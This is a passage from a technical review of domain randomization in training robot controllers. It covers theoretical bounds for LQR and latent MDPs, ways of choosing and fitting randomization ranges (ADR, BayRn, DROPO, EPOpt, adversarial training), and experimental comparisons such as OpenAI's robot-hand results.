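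Training on a fixed sample of systems brings back the simulation optimization bias. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) instead draw new systems for every gradient step, as most robot training does. They proved that this method can get as close as desired to the best controller for the whole distribution if each step uses enough systems. In their experiments, it produced better controllers than a fixed sample for the same amount of computing, and its results varied less between runs.

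Both proofs cover a very narrow range of variation. Nguyen-Le and Matni describe each system by a matrix and require that no two matrices differ by more than 1/50,000 in their units, or less if the systems have a high control cost. The values of b in the example above span 1.6, a range 80,000 times as wide. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Training often works well with wider variation, but the theory does not explain why.

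### Data requirements for linear systems

In the example, the engineer knew which values of b were possible. Usually this has to come from measurements, and the work on sample efficiency by Fujinami and colleagues examines how many are needed. They studied linear quadratic control, a standard benchmark in which the next state is a matrix A times the current state, plus a matrix B times the action, plus random noise. The cost is the long-run average of weighted squares of state and action. An engineer who doesn't know A and B runs N experiments with random actions and fits both matrices by least squares. This gives a best estimate and, around it, an ellipsoid of plausible values that contains the truth with high probability. There are then three ways to design a controller:

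- *Certainty equivalence* treats the best estimate as the truth and finds the optimal controller for it.
- *Robust control* looks for the controller whose worst excess cost anywhere in the ellipsoid is smallest. The excess cost in a system is the amount by which a controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible one there.
- *Domain randomization* draws systems uniformly from the ellipsoid and minimizes the average cost.

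In one of their examples, certainty equivalence overfits an estimate. Without control, the true system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, but the estimated multiplier is 1.01. Because the cost function penalizes actions heavily, the optimal controller for the estimate applies a gain of only 0.0424. The state then shrinks by about 3 per cent per step in the model but grows by nearly 1 per cent in the true system. Domain randomization over multipliers from 0.95 to 1.07 would need a gain above 0.07 to keep the average cost finite, and any gain that does so also stabilizes the true system.

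The table gives the main results. The middle column shows the excess cost in the true system once there is plenty of data, leaving out constant factors. The last column shows how many experiments are enough for the bound to hold, leaving out factors common to all three methods.

| Method | Leading error term | Experiments that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
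| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹¹ β¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d ‖HF⁻¹‖ / N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

- H measures how quickly the cost rises when the design relies on wrong parameters.
- F, the Fisher information, measures how much one experiment reveals about each parameter. HF⁻¹ is therefore large where errors are both likely and expensive.
- tr, the trace, adds up these contributions, while d‖HF⁻¹‖ counts all d parameters as if each were as bad as the worst.
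- ‖P‖ grows with the cost of controlling the true system even with the best controller, and β is the size of B or 1, whichever is larger.
- r is the distance over which the parameters can vary while a controller designed for one system in the range still stabilizes the others.

If one of ten parameters contributes 1 and the other nine contribute 0.01 each, the trace is 1.09, but the robust control term is 10.

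Fujinami and colleagues proved that domain randomization matches certainty equivalence in the leading term. Earlier work had shown that no method can achieve a better rate from such data. They also proved that the error of robust control falls as 1/N, where previous analyses had only shown 1/√N, and that, if r is not too small, robust control can start working with much less data than the bound for certainty equivalence requires.

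Their bound on the data domain randomization needs is larger than the bound for certainty equivalence, so they did not prove that it needs less. They conjecture that its true requirement lies between those of robust control and certainty equivalence, but they could not rule out that the averaged controller does very badly near the true system while doing well elsewhere in the ellipsoid. They also conjecture that the larger error term of robust control is unavoidable.

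Their simulations are consistent with both conjectures. In tests on an unstable system with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to achieve stability. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. It also did better than certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce.

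The advantage with plentiful data depends on narrowing the distribution as the estimate improves. The general bound contains a term proportional to the variance of the distribution, and this term shrinks with N only if the variance does. It corresponds to the extra 7 per cent that the cautious gain incurred at b = 1 because it was chosen to handle domains other than the real one as well.

### What memory adds

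The controllers discussed so far in this section choose each action from the current state alone. For some sets of domains, no controller of this kind works. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), with a either 1.1 or −1.1

With u = k·x, stability requires a + k to lie between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1, and for a = −1.1, between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single k stabilizes both systems. But the rule u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1), which uses the state one step earlier, stabilizes both, and the error shrinks by about 15 per cent per step in the long run. The rule works because two steps without control multiply the state by a², which is 1.21 whatever the sign of a.

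This rule never identifies the domain, but some systems require the controller to do so. Fujinami and colleagues state that no linear controller, with or without memory, can stabilize both versions of the system x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t), where b is either 1.1 or −1.1. A controller that can switch between rules can do this easily, at least without noise. It pushes once, observes which way the system moves, and then uses a gain with the right sign.

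The same method helps in the earlier example with b equal to 0.5, 1 or 2.1. If the controller uses k = 0.75 for the first step, the change in x reveals b exactly, and the next action can remove the remaining error. The cost is 1 + (1 − 0.75b)², which averages 1.26 over the three domains. The best fixed gain averaged 1.37, and a controller given b in advance would achieve 1. Even a first step with k = 1 would no longer be disastrous at b = 2.1, because the controller would correct its gain on the next step.

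How much memory a task needs is hard to know in advance. For three or more linear systems, no general procedure can determine how much history a linear controller needs to stabilize them all. Fujinami and colleagues therefore start with no memory and add more whenever training gets stuck. They tried this on a simulated pendulum with ten random combinations of mass and length, both between 0.5 and 5. Training succeeded only when the controller could use the current state and the four before it. In robotics, memory is usually a recurrent network, which carries internal values from one step to the next, or a list of recent readings, like the one used in place of body speed on the humanoid in the first section.

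### The latent-MDP model

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of controllers that adapt in this way. It treats each domain as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In a *latent MDP*, one domain is drawn at random at the start of an episode and stays fixed for all H steps. The controller is not told which domain was drawn, but it can base each action on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

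Chen and colleagues assume that training finds π*, the controller with the highest average return over M equally likely domains. They measure its *sim-to-real gap*, which is the return of the best possible controller for the real world minus the return of π* there. Each of the H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the gap can be at most H. They also assume that the real world is one of the M domains and that, in every domain, the controller can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so it can recover from any mistake.

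Suppose any two domains differ clearly somewhere, so that for some state and action the probabilities of the next state differ by at least δ in total. For this case they proved

gap = O( D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ )

where S is the number of states and O hides a constant factor. As episodes get longer, the gap grows only like log³H. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened this to M³ log(MH), leaving out D and δ. If the domains can be arbitrarily similar, Chen and colleagues proved the weaker bound

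gap = O( D √(M³ H log(MH)) )

which grows roughly like √H. The loss per step then falls like 1/√H, so a controller does better, on average per step, the longer it runs.

Nobody knows what π* does, so Chen and colleagues bound its loss by comparing it with a controller they design, whose behaviour they do know. When the domains clearly differ, this controller visits the states that best tell them apart, eliminates the domains that do not fit the observations, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. If it loses at most C in any domain, its total loss over all M domains is at most MC. The total for π* is no larger, because π* has the best average. No single loss can be negative, so π* loses at most MC in the real domain, whichever one that is.

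When domains are very similar, a loss of order √H is unavoidable. Suppose the controller loses ε per step by taking the wrong action. Because outcomes are random, it needs about 1/ε² steps to tell the domains apart, and loses about 1/ε in that time. If ε is 1/√H, this takes the whole episode and the loss is about √H. Chen and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(DMH) on the loss of any controller, including those with memory.

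These formulas show how the gap grows, but they are far too loose to predict its size for a robot. With ten domains, D = 10 and a hidden constant of 1, the √H bound drops below H, the largest possible gap, only after about 1.7 million steps. At 50 actions per second, a robot would need more than nine hours of continuous running to take that many steps.

Friction and mass vary continuously, so the simulator has infinitely many domains and almost never draws exactly the real one. The bound from Chen and colleagues therefore requires the return of π* to change smoothly between domains near the real one. It also divides by the probability of drawing a domain close to the real one. If one draw in 100 is close, the main term is 100 times larger than if every draw were close. A wider distribution is more likely to include the real world but makes domains near it rarer.

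The theory also assumes finite sets of states and actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that known bounds on the sim-to-real gap require at least the set of actions to be finite, while motor commands are usually continuous. The linear quadratic results above cover continuous actions, but only for linear systems.

### When the gap grows with the length of the run

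Memory does not help if the controller cannot gather information without risking an irreversible mistake. Chen and colleagues construct a case with M actions available at the start. In each domain, exactly one action leads to a state that earns 1 at every step from then on, and all the others lead to a state that earns nothing and has no exit. Nothing before the choice shows which action is right, so the controller has to guess. With ten domains, it loses nine tenths of the possible return on average, however long the episode. A robot faces a similar problem when a wrong first move sends it over an edge or puts an object out of reach.

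In a second construction, the controller can recover from any mistake, but the real domain is so unusual that searching for it lowers the average reward. One action always earns ½. The other earns less than ¼ in 4H + 4 ordinary domains and 1 in a single exceptional domain. Trying the second action once loses at least ¼ in each ordinary domain, or H + 1 in total, and gains at most H/2 in the exceptional one, so the controller with the best average never tries it. If the exceptional domain is the real world, this controller loses ½ at every step, and the gap is H/2. This happens even though training included the real world and the controller had a perfect memory.

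### If the real world is not among the domains

Like the SPOTA stopping rule, all of these guarantees require the real world to be one of the simulated domains, or at least within the range of the distribution. In their study of sample efficiency, Fujinami and colleagues regard tolerance of wrong models as a key reason domain randomization works in practice, but leave the theory to future work.

A delay of one step in the earlier example shows what can go wrong. The real machine now follows

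x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t−1)

and the controller u = −k·x is stable only if bk is below 1, half the limit without the delay. The gain of 0.75, which was stable in the simulator at b = 0.5, 1 and 2.1, still works at the two lower strengths. At 2.1 the error grows by about 25 per cent per step. Training included the correct value of b, but this did not help, because the safe gain for that value depends on the delay. Had the engineer varied the delay as well, training would have had to choose a gain below 0.48.

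A controller with memory can do worse than a fixed one. Suppose the real strength is 1 and the adaptive controller makes its first push. Because of the delay, x does not move at first. This happens in none of the simulated domains, but the weakest one, b = 0.5, comes closest. If the controller settles on that value, it switches to a gain of 2, and the error then grows by 41 per cent per step. The fixed gain of 0.75 would have been stable. A controller that kept revising its estimate might recover, but it would still be choosing among domains that all omit the delay.

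Fickinger and colleagues analysed the related problem of fitting a distribution of simulators to recorded data from the real machine. If no simulator in the family is correct, the fit converges to whichever distribution gives the data the highest likelihood. That distribution need not lead to the best controller, as the delay example shows.

A small mismatch may do little harm if the return changes smoothly from the nearest simulated domain to the real one, but it can still cause a controller to break a hard safety limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real world, yet every controller that domain randomization can produce breaks a safety limit in the real world. The simulators slightly underestimate how often the more rewarding action leads to harm, so the action stays within the limit in all of them but exceeds it in reality. Changing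 how often training uses each simulator does not help, because the best controller takes that action regardless of the mix.

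## Choosing what to vary and how widely

An engineer has to choose the training domains without knowing the real friction, delay and wear exactly. The engineer decides which quantities to vary, how often to redraw them and how widely to spread them, and also chooses the training objective, which can be to maximize the average return or to give more weight to the worst cases.

### Parameters and disturbances

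A parameter is worth varying if its real value is uncertain and performance depends on it. In their review, Muratore and colleagues point out that the mass of an ideal rolling ball does not affect the task, while the length of a pendulum is critical to balancing it. In *GS-Playground*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add noise to every simulated sensor and vary physical quantities that are hard to measure, such as inertia and centre of mass. Walking robots usually train on varied terrain and foot contact, and drones train with random gusts. Random delays and motor noise are common in many tasks.

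Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a short list of parameters, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With three values each, five parameters have 243 combinations and 20 have about 3.5 billion. A random sample can estimate the average return, but it leaves nearly all of these combinations untried. They also suggest varying something visible, such as the length of a limb, so that an engineer can check on screen that the simulator is using the intended values.

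Random forces can partly make up for effects that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the real robot has mass m and carries a load Δm that the simulator omits. A force F then produces an acceleration a according to

F = (m + Δm)·a, or equivalently m·a = F − Δm·a

In a simulator of the unloaded robot, a missing load of mass Δm is equivalent to an extra force of −Δm·a, where a is the load's acceleration. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds on this idea by treating modelling errors as forces. Occasional random pushes do not reproduce the effect of a load, because they come at arbitrary moments, while a load resists every acceleration. They can still teach the controller to recover from unexpected motion. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), an OpenAI project, instead used neural networks with random weights to generate disturbances.

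Varying some parameters can also make a controller more tolerant of errors in others. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper with varied friction, damping and joint inertia but a fixed torso mass. The hopper could still hop with a broad range of other torso masses, though the range was broader when they varied the mass too. Varying other parameters does not always help, as the delay example in the previous section showed. If an engineer knows about an effect and can simulate it, varying it directly is safer.

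### Redrawing per episode or per step

Most robot training draws the domain parameters once per episode, so each episode represents a different machine. Redrawing them at every step can break the simulated physics. Muratore and colleagues describe a stack of cubes whose side lengths change while their positions stay the same, so neighbouring cubes overlap or lose contact. The simulator can move the cubes to keep the stack intact. This is harmless once at the start, but doing it at every step would create artificial movement.

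Sensor errors can last for a whole run or change with every reading. A badly calibrated joint sensor may always read two degrees too high, while electrical noise keeps changing. A controller with memory can average out the electrical noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and each reading is independent, the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. Averaging does not reduce the calibration error, so a controller trained only with noise that changes with every reading could learn to rely too heavily on its averages. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* used both kinds of error, drawing one error at the start of each episode and adding new noise at every step.

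### Ranges for a humanoid robot

*From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy human movements reconstructed from AI-generated videos. The table lists its main randomization ranges. The noise follows a normal distribution, and all other quantities are uniform over their ranges.

| Quantity | Range | When drawn | Real uncertainty |
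|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction | Every 5 s | Knocks and bumps |
| Ground friction | 0.4 to 1.25 | At reset | Different floor surfaces |
| Centre of mass of the base | −100 to 100 (unit printed as grams) | At reset | Unevenly distributed weight |
| Mass of body parts | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | At reset | Parts heavier or lighter than in the model |
| Gains of the joint controllers | 0.75 to 1.25 times nominal | At reset | Joints that respond more or less stiffly than expected |
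| Motor strength | 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal | At reset | Battery charge and motor wear |
| Control delay | 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps | At reset | Lag between observation and movement |
| Offset of the target points | −0.02 to 0.02 m | At reset | Drift in the movement to be copied |
| Joint angle noise | Normal, 0.01 rad | As sensor noise | Imprecise joint sensors |
| Target point noise | Normal, 0.05 m | As input noise | Errors in reconstructing movement from video |

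The grams are probably a mistake, since a shift in the centre of mass is a distance. The delay is also ambiguous, because the controller runs 50 times a second and the physics 200 times. Three steps are 60 milliseconds if they are control steps, but 15 if they are physics steps. An engineer would need to know which kind is meant to compare the range with a real robot's delay.

Most of these limits are round numbers, which suggests that researchers chose them more by judgement than by measurement. For sensor noise, Muratore and colleagues advise analysing real signals first, because too little simulated noise has no effect and too much makes training fail. Others vary every property by the same percentage. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) varied six properties of a model car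 powertrain, including two masses and the play between gear teeth, by 50 per cent either way. They later concluded from the remaining vibration that they had randomized too much.

### Correlated values and impossible machines

Engineers usually draw each parameter independently, even when the real quantities change together. Wear may weaken one of the humanoid's motors, but a low battery weakens all of them. During training, one network received a separate strength value for each of the robot's 23 joints. If these values were independent, all 23 motors would be at least 20 per cent too weak in only about one draw in a trillion, and the average strength would stay within 12 per cent of nominal in about 95 per cent of draws. To simulate a low battery, an engineer could draw one factor for the whole robot and multiply it by a separate factor for each motor, drawn from a narrower range.

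Drawing parameters independently can also produce objects that cannot exist. A body's moment of inertia about an axis measures how hard it is to start the body turning about that axis. No rigid body can have one moment greater than the sum of the other two about its three main axes. A thin, flat, square plate is exactly at this limit, with moments in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2. If an engineer varies the plate's three moments independently and symmetrically around their true values, about half of the draws break the rule. The engineer can avoid this by drawing the plate's dimensions and density and calculating its mass and moments from them.

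Muratore and colleagues found that most randomization methods cannot guarantee physically possible values. Unrealistic textures have helped to train vision systems, but Muratore and colleagues knew of no evidence that physically impossible values help to train controllers, and such values can make the simulation numerically unstable. A simple safeguard is to draw the logarithm of a mass and convert it back, which guarantees a positive number, although a very low mass can still require a different method of solving the equations of motion.

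Some combinations of values are possible but rare, and these may be much harder than typical draws. Yonezawa and colleagues tested controllers trained with domain randomization alone on 100 random draws, and then on all 256 combinations of the extreme values of eight quantities (the six physical properties and two target levels). Both sets were within the training ranges, but the average tracking error was 0.95 on the random draws and 1.48 on the extreme combinations. How much this matters depends on how likely a real powertrain is to have such a combination.

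### Automatic domain randomization

With fixed ranges, an engineer chooses the limits, trains a controller, tries it on the robot and revises the limits by hand. Automatic domain randomization (ADR), the method that *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* introduced and used to train a robot hand to manipulate the cube, makes the revisions during training:

1. Start with a single value for each parameter, calibrated against the real robot. Every range then has zero width.
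2. In some of the runs, pick one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the other parameters from their own ranges, run the controller and record its score for that end.
3. In the remaining runs, draw all the parameters from their ranges and train on the results.
4. When an end has enough scores, average them and clear the record. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward. Otherwise leave it where it is.
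5. Continue until training is complete.

Suppose friction currently ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the step is 0.05. If the controller does well enough with friction fixed at 0.8, the lower end moves to 0.75. The robot hand was scored by the number of target positions it reached in an episode. The team also trained the controller on the scoring runs to avoid wasting them, so the ends of the ranges came up more often in training than they would have under uniform sampling.

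ADR begins with an easy problem and makes it harder as the controller improves. The team also hoped that there would eventually be too many domains for the controller to memorize a solution for each, so that a controller with memory would have to learn to adapt during a run. To check whether wider training ranges helped, they tested the controller on a hand-designed distribution it had never trained on, and its performance improved as the ranges widened.

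ADR sets its ranges by what the controller can handle, which may differ from what the real robot will encounter. If training stalls at a delay of 20 milliseconds and the real delay is 40, ADR cannot detect the shortfall. If a parameter barely affects the task, its range can grow far beyond any realistic value. Each scoring run also fixes only one parameter at an extreme, so ADR can widen every range without ever testing the extreme combinations that Yonezawa and colleagues found difficult.

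### Fitting the distribution to real returns

To use evidence from the real machine, an engineer can judge a distribution by how well the controllers trained on it perform there. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, call their version of this Bayesian Domain Randomization, or BayRn. It describes the distribution by a list of numbers φ (phi), such as the mean and variance of each parameter, and solves two problems, one inside the other:

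φ* = arg max J_real(θ*(φ))

θ*(φ) = arg max E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p_φ(ξ)

Here "arg max" means the value that gives the highest result. The second line is ordinary domain randomization for a given φ. The first looks for the φ whose controller earns the highest return on the real robot. Each φ costs a full training run and several real trials, so BayRn has to choose carefully which ones to try:

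1. Pick several distributions at random, usually about 5 to 10. Train a controller on each and measure its average return on the robot.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the real return for any untried φ and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Choose the φ with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. This favours distributions that look promising or about which little is known.
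4. Train a controller on that distribution, test it on the robot and add the result to the model.
5. Stop when the real return passes a chosen threshold or the budget runs out. Then train a final controller on the distribution that the model now favours.

In one task, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The search covered eight numbers, the mean and variance of each of two masses and two lengths. The means could vary by up to 20 per cent either side of a central value, and the standard deviations could range from 0.1 to 10 per cent of that value. Searching over every row of the humanoid table would involve many more numbers and probably many more real trials.

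BayRn also has to run poorly trained controllers on real hardware, at least early in the search. According to the review by Muratore and colleagues, this is where methods that adapt their distribution to real data are most likely to fail.

### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

Recorded data can reduce or remove the need for such trials. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew many sets of parameters and gave more weight to those that best explained runs on the target machine. With a simulated hopper as the target, five runs were enough to find a controller that kept it hopping for a whole episode without falling. The method worked reliably unless the initial distribution made the true values very unlikely. But each round needed a new run with the current controller.

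*DROPO* (2022) uses only data collected beforehand, which can come from human demonstrations or any safe controller. Each record consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The method looks for the φ that maximizes

Σᵢ log E[ P_ξ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ], with ξ drawn from p_φ(ξ)

P_ξ is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ assigns to the recorded next state. For each record, the method averages this probability over the parameter distribution, then sums the logarithms of these averages. The sum is highest for the distribution under which the real data are most probable. As Fickinger and colleagues describe it, DROPO fits the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, so it can represent parameters that vary together. It does not require the simulator's equations or their derivatives.

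Fickinger and colleagues proved in 2025 that, as the amount of data grows, this kind of fit converges to the true parameters ξ* with a variance of zero. The main assumptions are:

- Some setting ξ* of the simulator matches the real machine exactly.
- The search covers a bounded set of distributions, and the simulator's predictions change continuously with ξ.
- Every candidate distribution gives each recorded transition a probability above some fixed positive minimum. A simulator with no randomness would normally fail this condition, because its predictions never match real readings exactly.
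- Only the distribution concentrated on ξ* reproduces the machine's behaviour in the kind of situations recorded.

With an additional limit on how fast the log-probabilities can change with φ, they proved a stronger form of convergence.

The last assumption in the list can fail even with unlimited data. If a robot's movement depends only on motor strength divided by mass, doubling both leaves the movement unchanged, so no recording of it can determine either value separately. This ambiguity may not harm a controller on the same task, but it could if the robot later had to carry a load.

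With enough data and a correct simulator, the variance of the randomized parameters falls to zero, leaving ordinary parameter estimation. This suits one machine that never changes, but it does not account for later wear, a new floor or another robot of the same model. An engineer who expects such changes has to restore the variation.

Fitting to data and fitting to returns can give very different results when the simulator is wrong. The machine in the earlier example has strength b = 1 and a one-step delay that the simulator omits. If the recorded actions were random and independent, each movement depends on the previous action and is unrelated to the current one, so a least-squares fit would put b near zero. If the engineer restricts b to between 0.5 and 2.1, the fit settles at 0.5 and training chooses a gain of 2, which is unstable on the real machine.

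Even training with the correct value, b = 1, would lead to a gain of 1, and the real error would never die away. A search based on real returns could find that training with b = 2 works well, because this wrong value compensates for the missing delay. It leads to a gain of 0.5, which makes the real error shrink by about 29 per cent per step in the long run.

### Average, worst fraction or adversary

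After setting the distribution, the designer still has to choose what to maximize. The table shows hypothetical scores for three controllers under different disturbances. The worst fifth is the average score of the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of runs, which here are the runs with a push.

| Controller | No push (80% of runs) | Light push (15%) | Hard push (5%) | Average | Worst fifth | Worst case |
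|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0 | **89** | 45 | 0 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 20 | 85 | **65** | 20 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 50 | 58 | 50 | **50** |

Ordinary domain randomization selects controller A, although A always fails after a hard push. An objective based on the worst fifth selects B, which scores 4 points lower on average than A but does much better after a push. Training against an adversary that can choose any of these disturbances selects C, because the adversary would always choose the most harmful one. C scores poorly in ordinary conditions, but those conditions have no weight in the adversary's objective.

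EPOpt uses the worst-fraction objective, known as conditional value at risk. It maximizes

E[ J(θ, ξ) | J(θ, ξ) ≤ q_ε(θ) ]

where q_ε is the return that a fraction ε (epsilon) of domains fall at or below. With ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 domains in each training round and ran the controller once in each. With ε = 0.1, they kept the 24 runs with the lowest returns and updated the controller using only those. Since there is just one run per domain, the method cannot tell a difficult domain from an unlucky start.

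Using only the worst runs from the beginning made training unstable when ε was small. An untrained controller's worst runs contain few successful actions to reinforce. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100. They then tested the controllers on a grid of domain parameters:

| Fraction ε | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
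|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3126 | 1241 | 3412 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 1833 | 3362 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 2848 | 3286 |
| 0.05 | 2889 | 2633 | 2939 |

A return above about 2,500 means the hopper got through the episode without falling. Reducing ε from 0.4 to 0.1 lowered the mean by only 2 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile, lifting it above that level. Reducing ε further to 0.05 lowered all three figures and raised the 5th percentile only from 1,618 to 1,662. This may be because each update then used only 12 runs.

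*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* replaces the random disturbances with a second neural network, the adversary. This applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. Training alternates between the two networks, so the adversary keeps finding new weaknesses as the controller removes old ones. The objective is

max over θ of min over d of J(θ, d)

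where d is the adversary's disturbance. The adversary can time its forces to the robot's movement, for instance by pushing just as a foot lands, which random pushes seldom do.

An adversary without limits makes the task impossible to learn. If it can push so hard that every controller falls and scores 0, the worst case is 0 for A, B and C, and also for a controller that has learned nothing. The worst-case score then no longer shows which changes are improvements. If the same push came up at random in one run in a thousand, the averages would drop by only 0.1 per cent and A would still rank first. The worst-fraction objective also gives no signal if impossible domains fill the whole fraction, which is another reason to avoid unrealistically wide ranges.

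A reasonable limit on disturbances depends on the strength of the machine. If the controller can move a robot by at most 1 unit per step and the adversary can push it by 2, the error can grow by at least 1 unit per step whatever the controller does. With a limit of 0.5, the controller can always counteract the push. *LiRA* (2024) sets a maximum disturbance in advance and keeps the disturbances centred on zero, so that they do not consistently push in one direction.

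Even if a trained controller could withstand disturbances at the limit, they may be too large for one early in training. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the controller, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper therefore scores the adversary by the total cost it causes divided by the total squared size of its disturbances. If a push of size 1 causes a cost of 2, the ratio is 2. A push of size 3 that causes a cost of 9 has a ratio of 1, so the adversary scores higher with the smaller push.

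## Trials of randomized against unrandomized training

Random variation is worth the extra training only if it produces controllers that work better outside the simulator. To test this directly, researchers train two controllers in the same way, one on varied domains and one on a single domain, and run both under the same conditions. Testing in either the varied or the unvaried simulator favours the controller that trained there. Trials on the real machine show which controller transfers, but they are slow and can break the machine, so researchers often run only 10 to 30 per controller.

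### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with their puck-pushing arm. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm and instead randomized its physics over wide ranges. Each link's mass varied from 0.25 to 4 times its default value, joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, and the puck's friction setting from 0.1 to 5. A run succeeded if the puck ended within 7 centimetres of its target. All the simulated tests used randomized physics.

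| Controller | Success in simulation (100 runs) | Success on the real arm | Real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last 8 states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The top and bottom rows differ in memory as well as randomization, so the fair comparison is between the first two rows. The first had no successes in 10 runs, and the second had 8 in 12. If randomization made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 650. The benefit of recurrent memory on the real arm is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between 67 and 89 per cent about one time in ten.

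The team then retrained the recurrent controller several times, removing one source of variation at a time. Success on the real robot fell to 25 per cent without sensor noise, 29 per cent with a fixed time between actions, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction and 64 per cent with fixed link masses. Each figure comes from only 12 to 27 runs, but they suggest that varying the sensor noise and the time between actions mattered more than varying the link masses. The fully randomized controller succeeded 91 per cent of the time even with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck.

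### Turning a block in a robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one random orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. Training varied the masses by up to 50 per cent, friction by 30 per cent and the size of the block by 5 per cent. It also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as slack in the motors, delays and small random forces on the block.

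The team trained five controllers, leaving out a different group of variations each time, and gave each one 10 trials on the real hand. They interleaved the trials so that any change in the hand during testing would affect all five.

| Left out of training | Mean targets reached | Median | Best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| Sensor noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| Variation in physics | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
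| Unmodelled effects | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| All of these | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

Six of the ten trials with full randomization beat the best trial without any. Training with sensor noise made little difference here because a precise motion-capture system tracked the block. When the hand relied on cameras, leaving the noise out of training cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. Each row represents a single trained network, so the trials show how much that network's results varied, but not how much they would have changed if it had been retrained.

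The team trained two further controllers with all the variations but without memory. Their medians were 3.5 and 3, compared with 13 for the one with memory, although the team tested them at different times. In the unvaried simulator, controllers learned equally fast and performed equally well with or without memory. This fits the theory that memory helps a controller adapt to its domain. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the internal values of the network with memory correctly indicated 80 per cent of the time whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

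Randomization made training much longer. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) without it and 100 years (50 hours) with it. A large gap also remained between simulation, where the controller had a median of 50, and the real hand, where it had a median of 13.

### Wider ranges and the Rubik's cube

A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* retested the 2018 controller on the hand then in use. Its median dropped from 13 to 2, presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed. The paper then compared two new controllers, one trained on the hand-picked ranges of 2018 and the other with automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges as the controller improves. The networks were the same, and both controllers trained for almost 14 days. By the paper's own measure of width, the automatic ranges ended up at least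 1.6 times as wide on average.

In simulation, the controller with hand-picked ranges did slightly better on its own training distribution, averaging 42.5 targets against 40.5. On the real hand, it averaged 2.7 targets in 10 trials, while the other averaged 13.3. Much longer training at a larger scale, with still wider ranges, raised the real-hand average to 32.0. Because of the extra training, this improvement was not due to the ranges alone.

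The Rubik's cube was much harder. The test sequence had 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube. The controller trained on hand-picked ranges averaged 1.8 of these moves, and one trained for the same time on ranges chosen automatically averaged 3.8. The best controller, after months of training, averaged 26.8. It completed the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the face angles. When the face angles also had to be measured by cameras, the controller never completed the sequence.

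The clearest comparison with unrandomized training used the network that located the cube in camera images. Without randomization, its average orientation error was 4.0 degrees on simulated images and 128.8 degrees on real ones, about what random guessing would give. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

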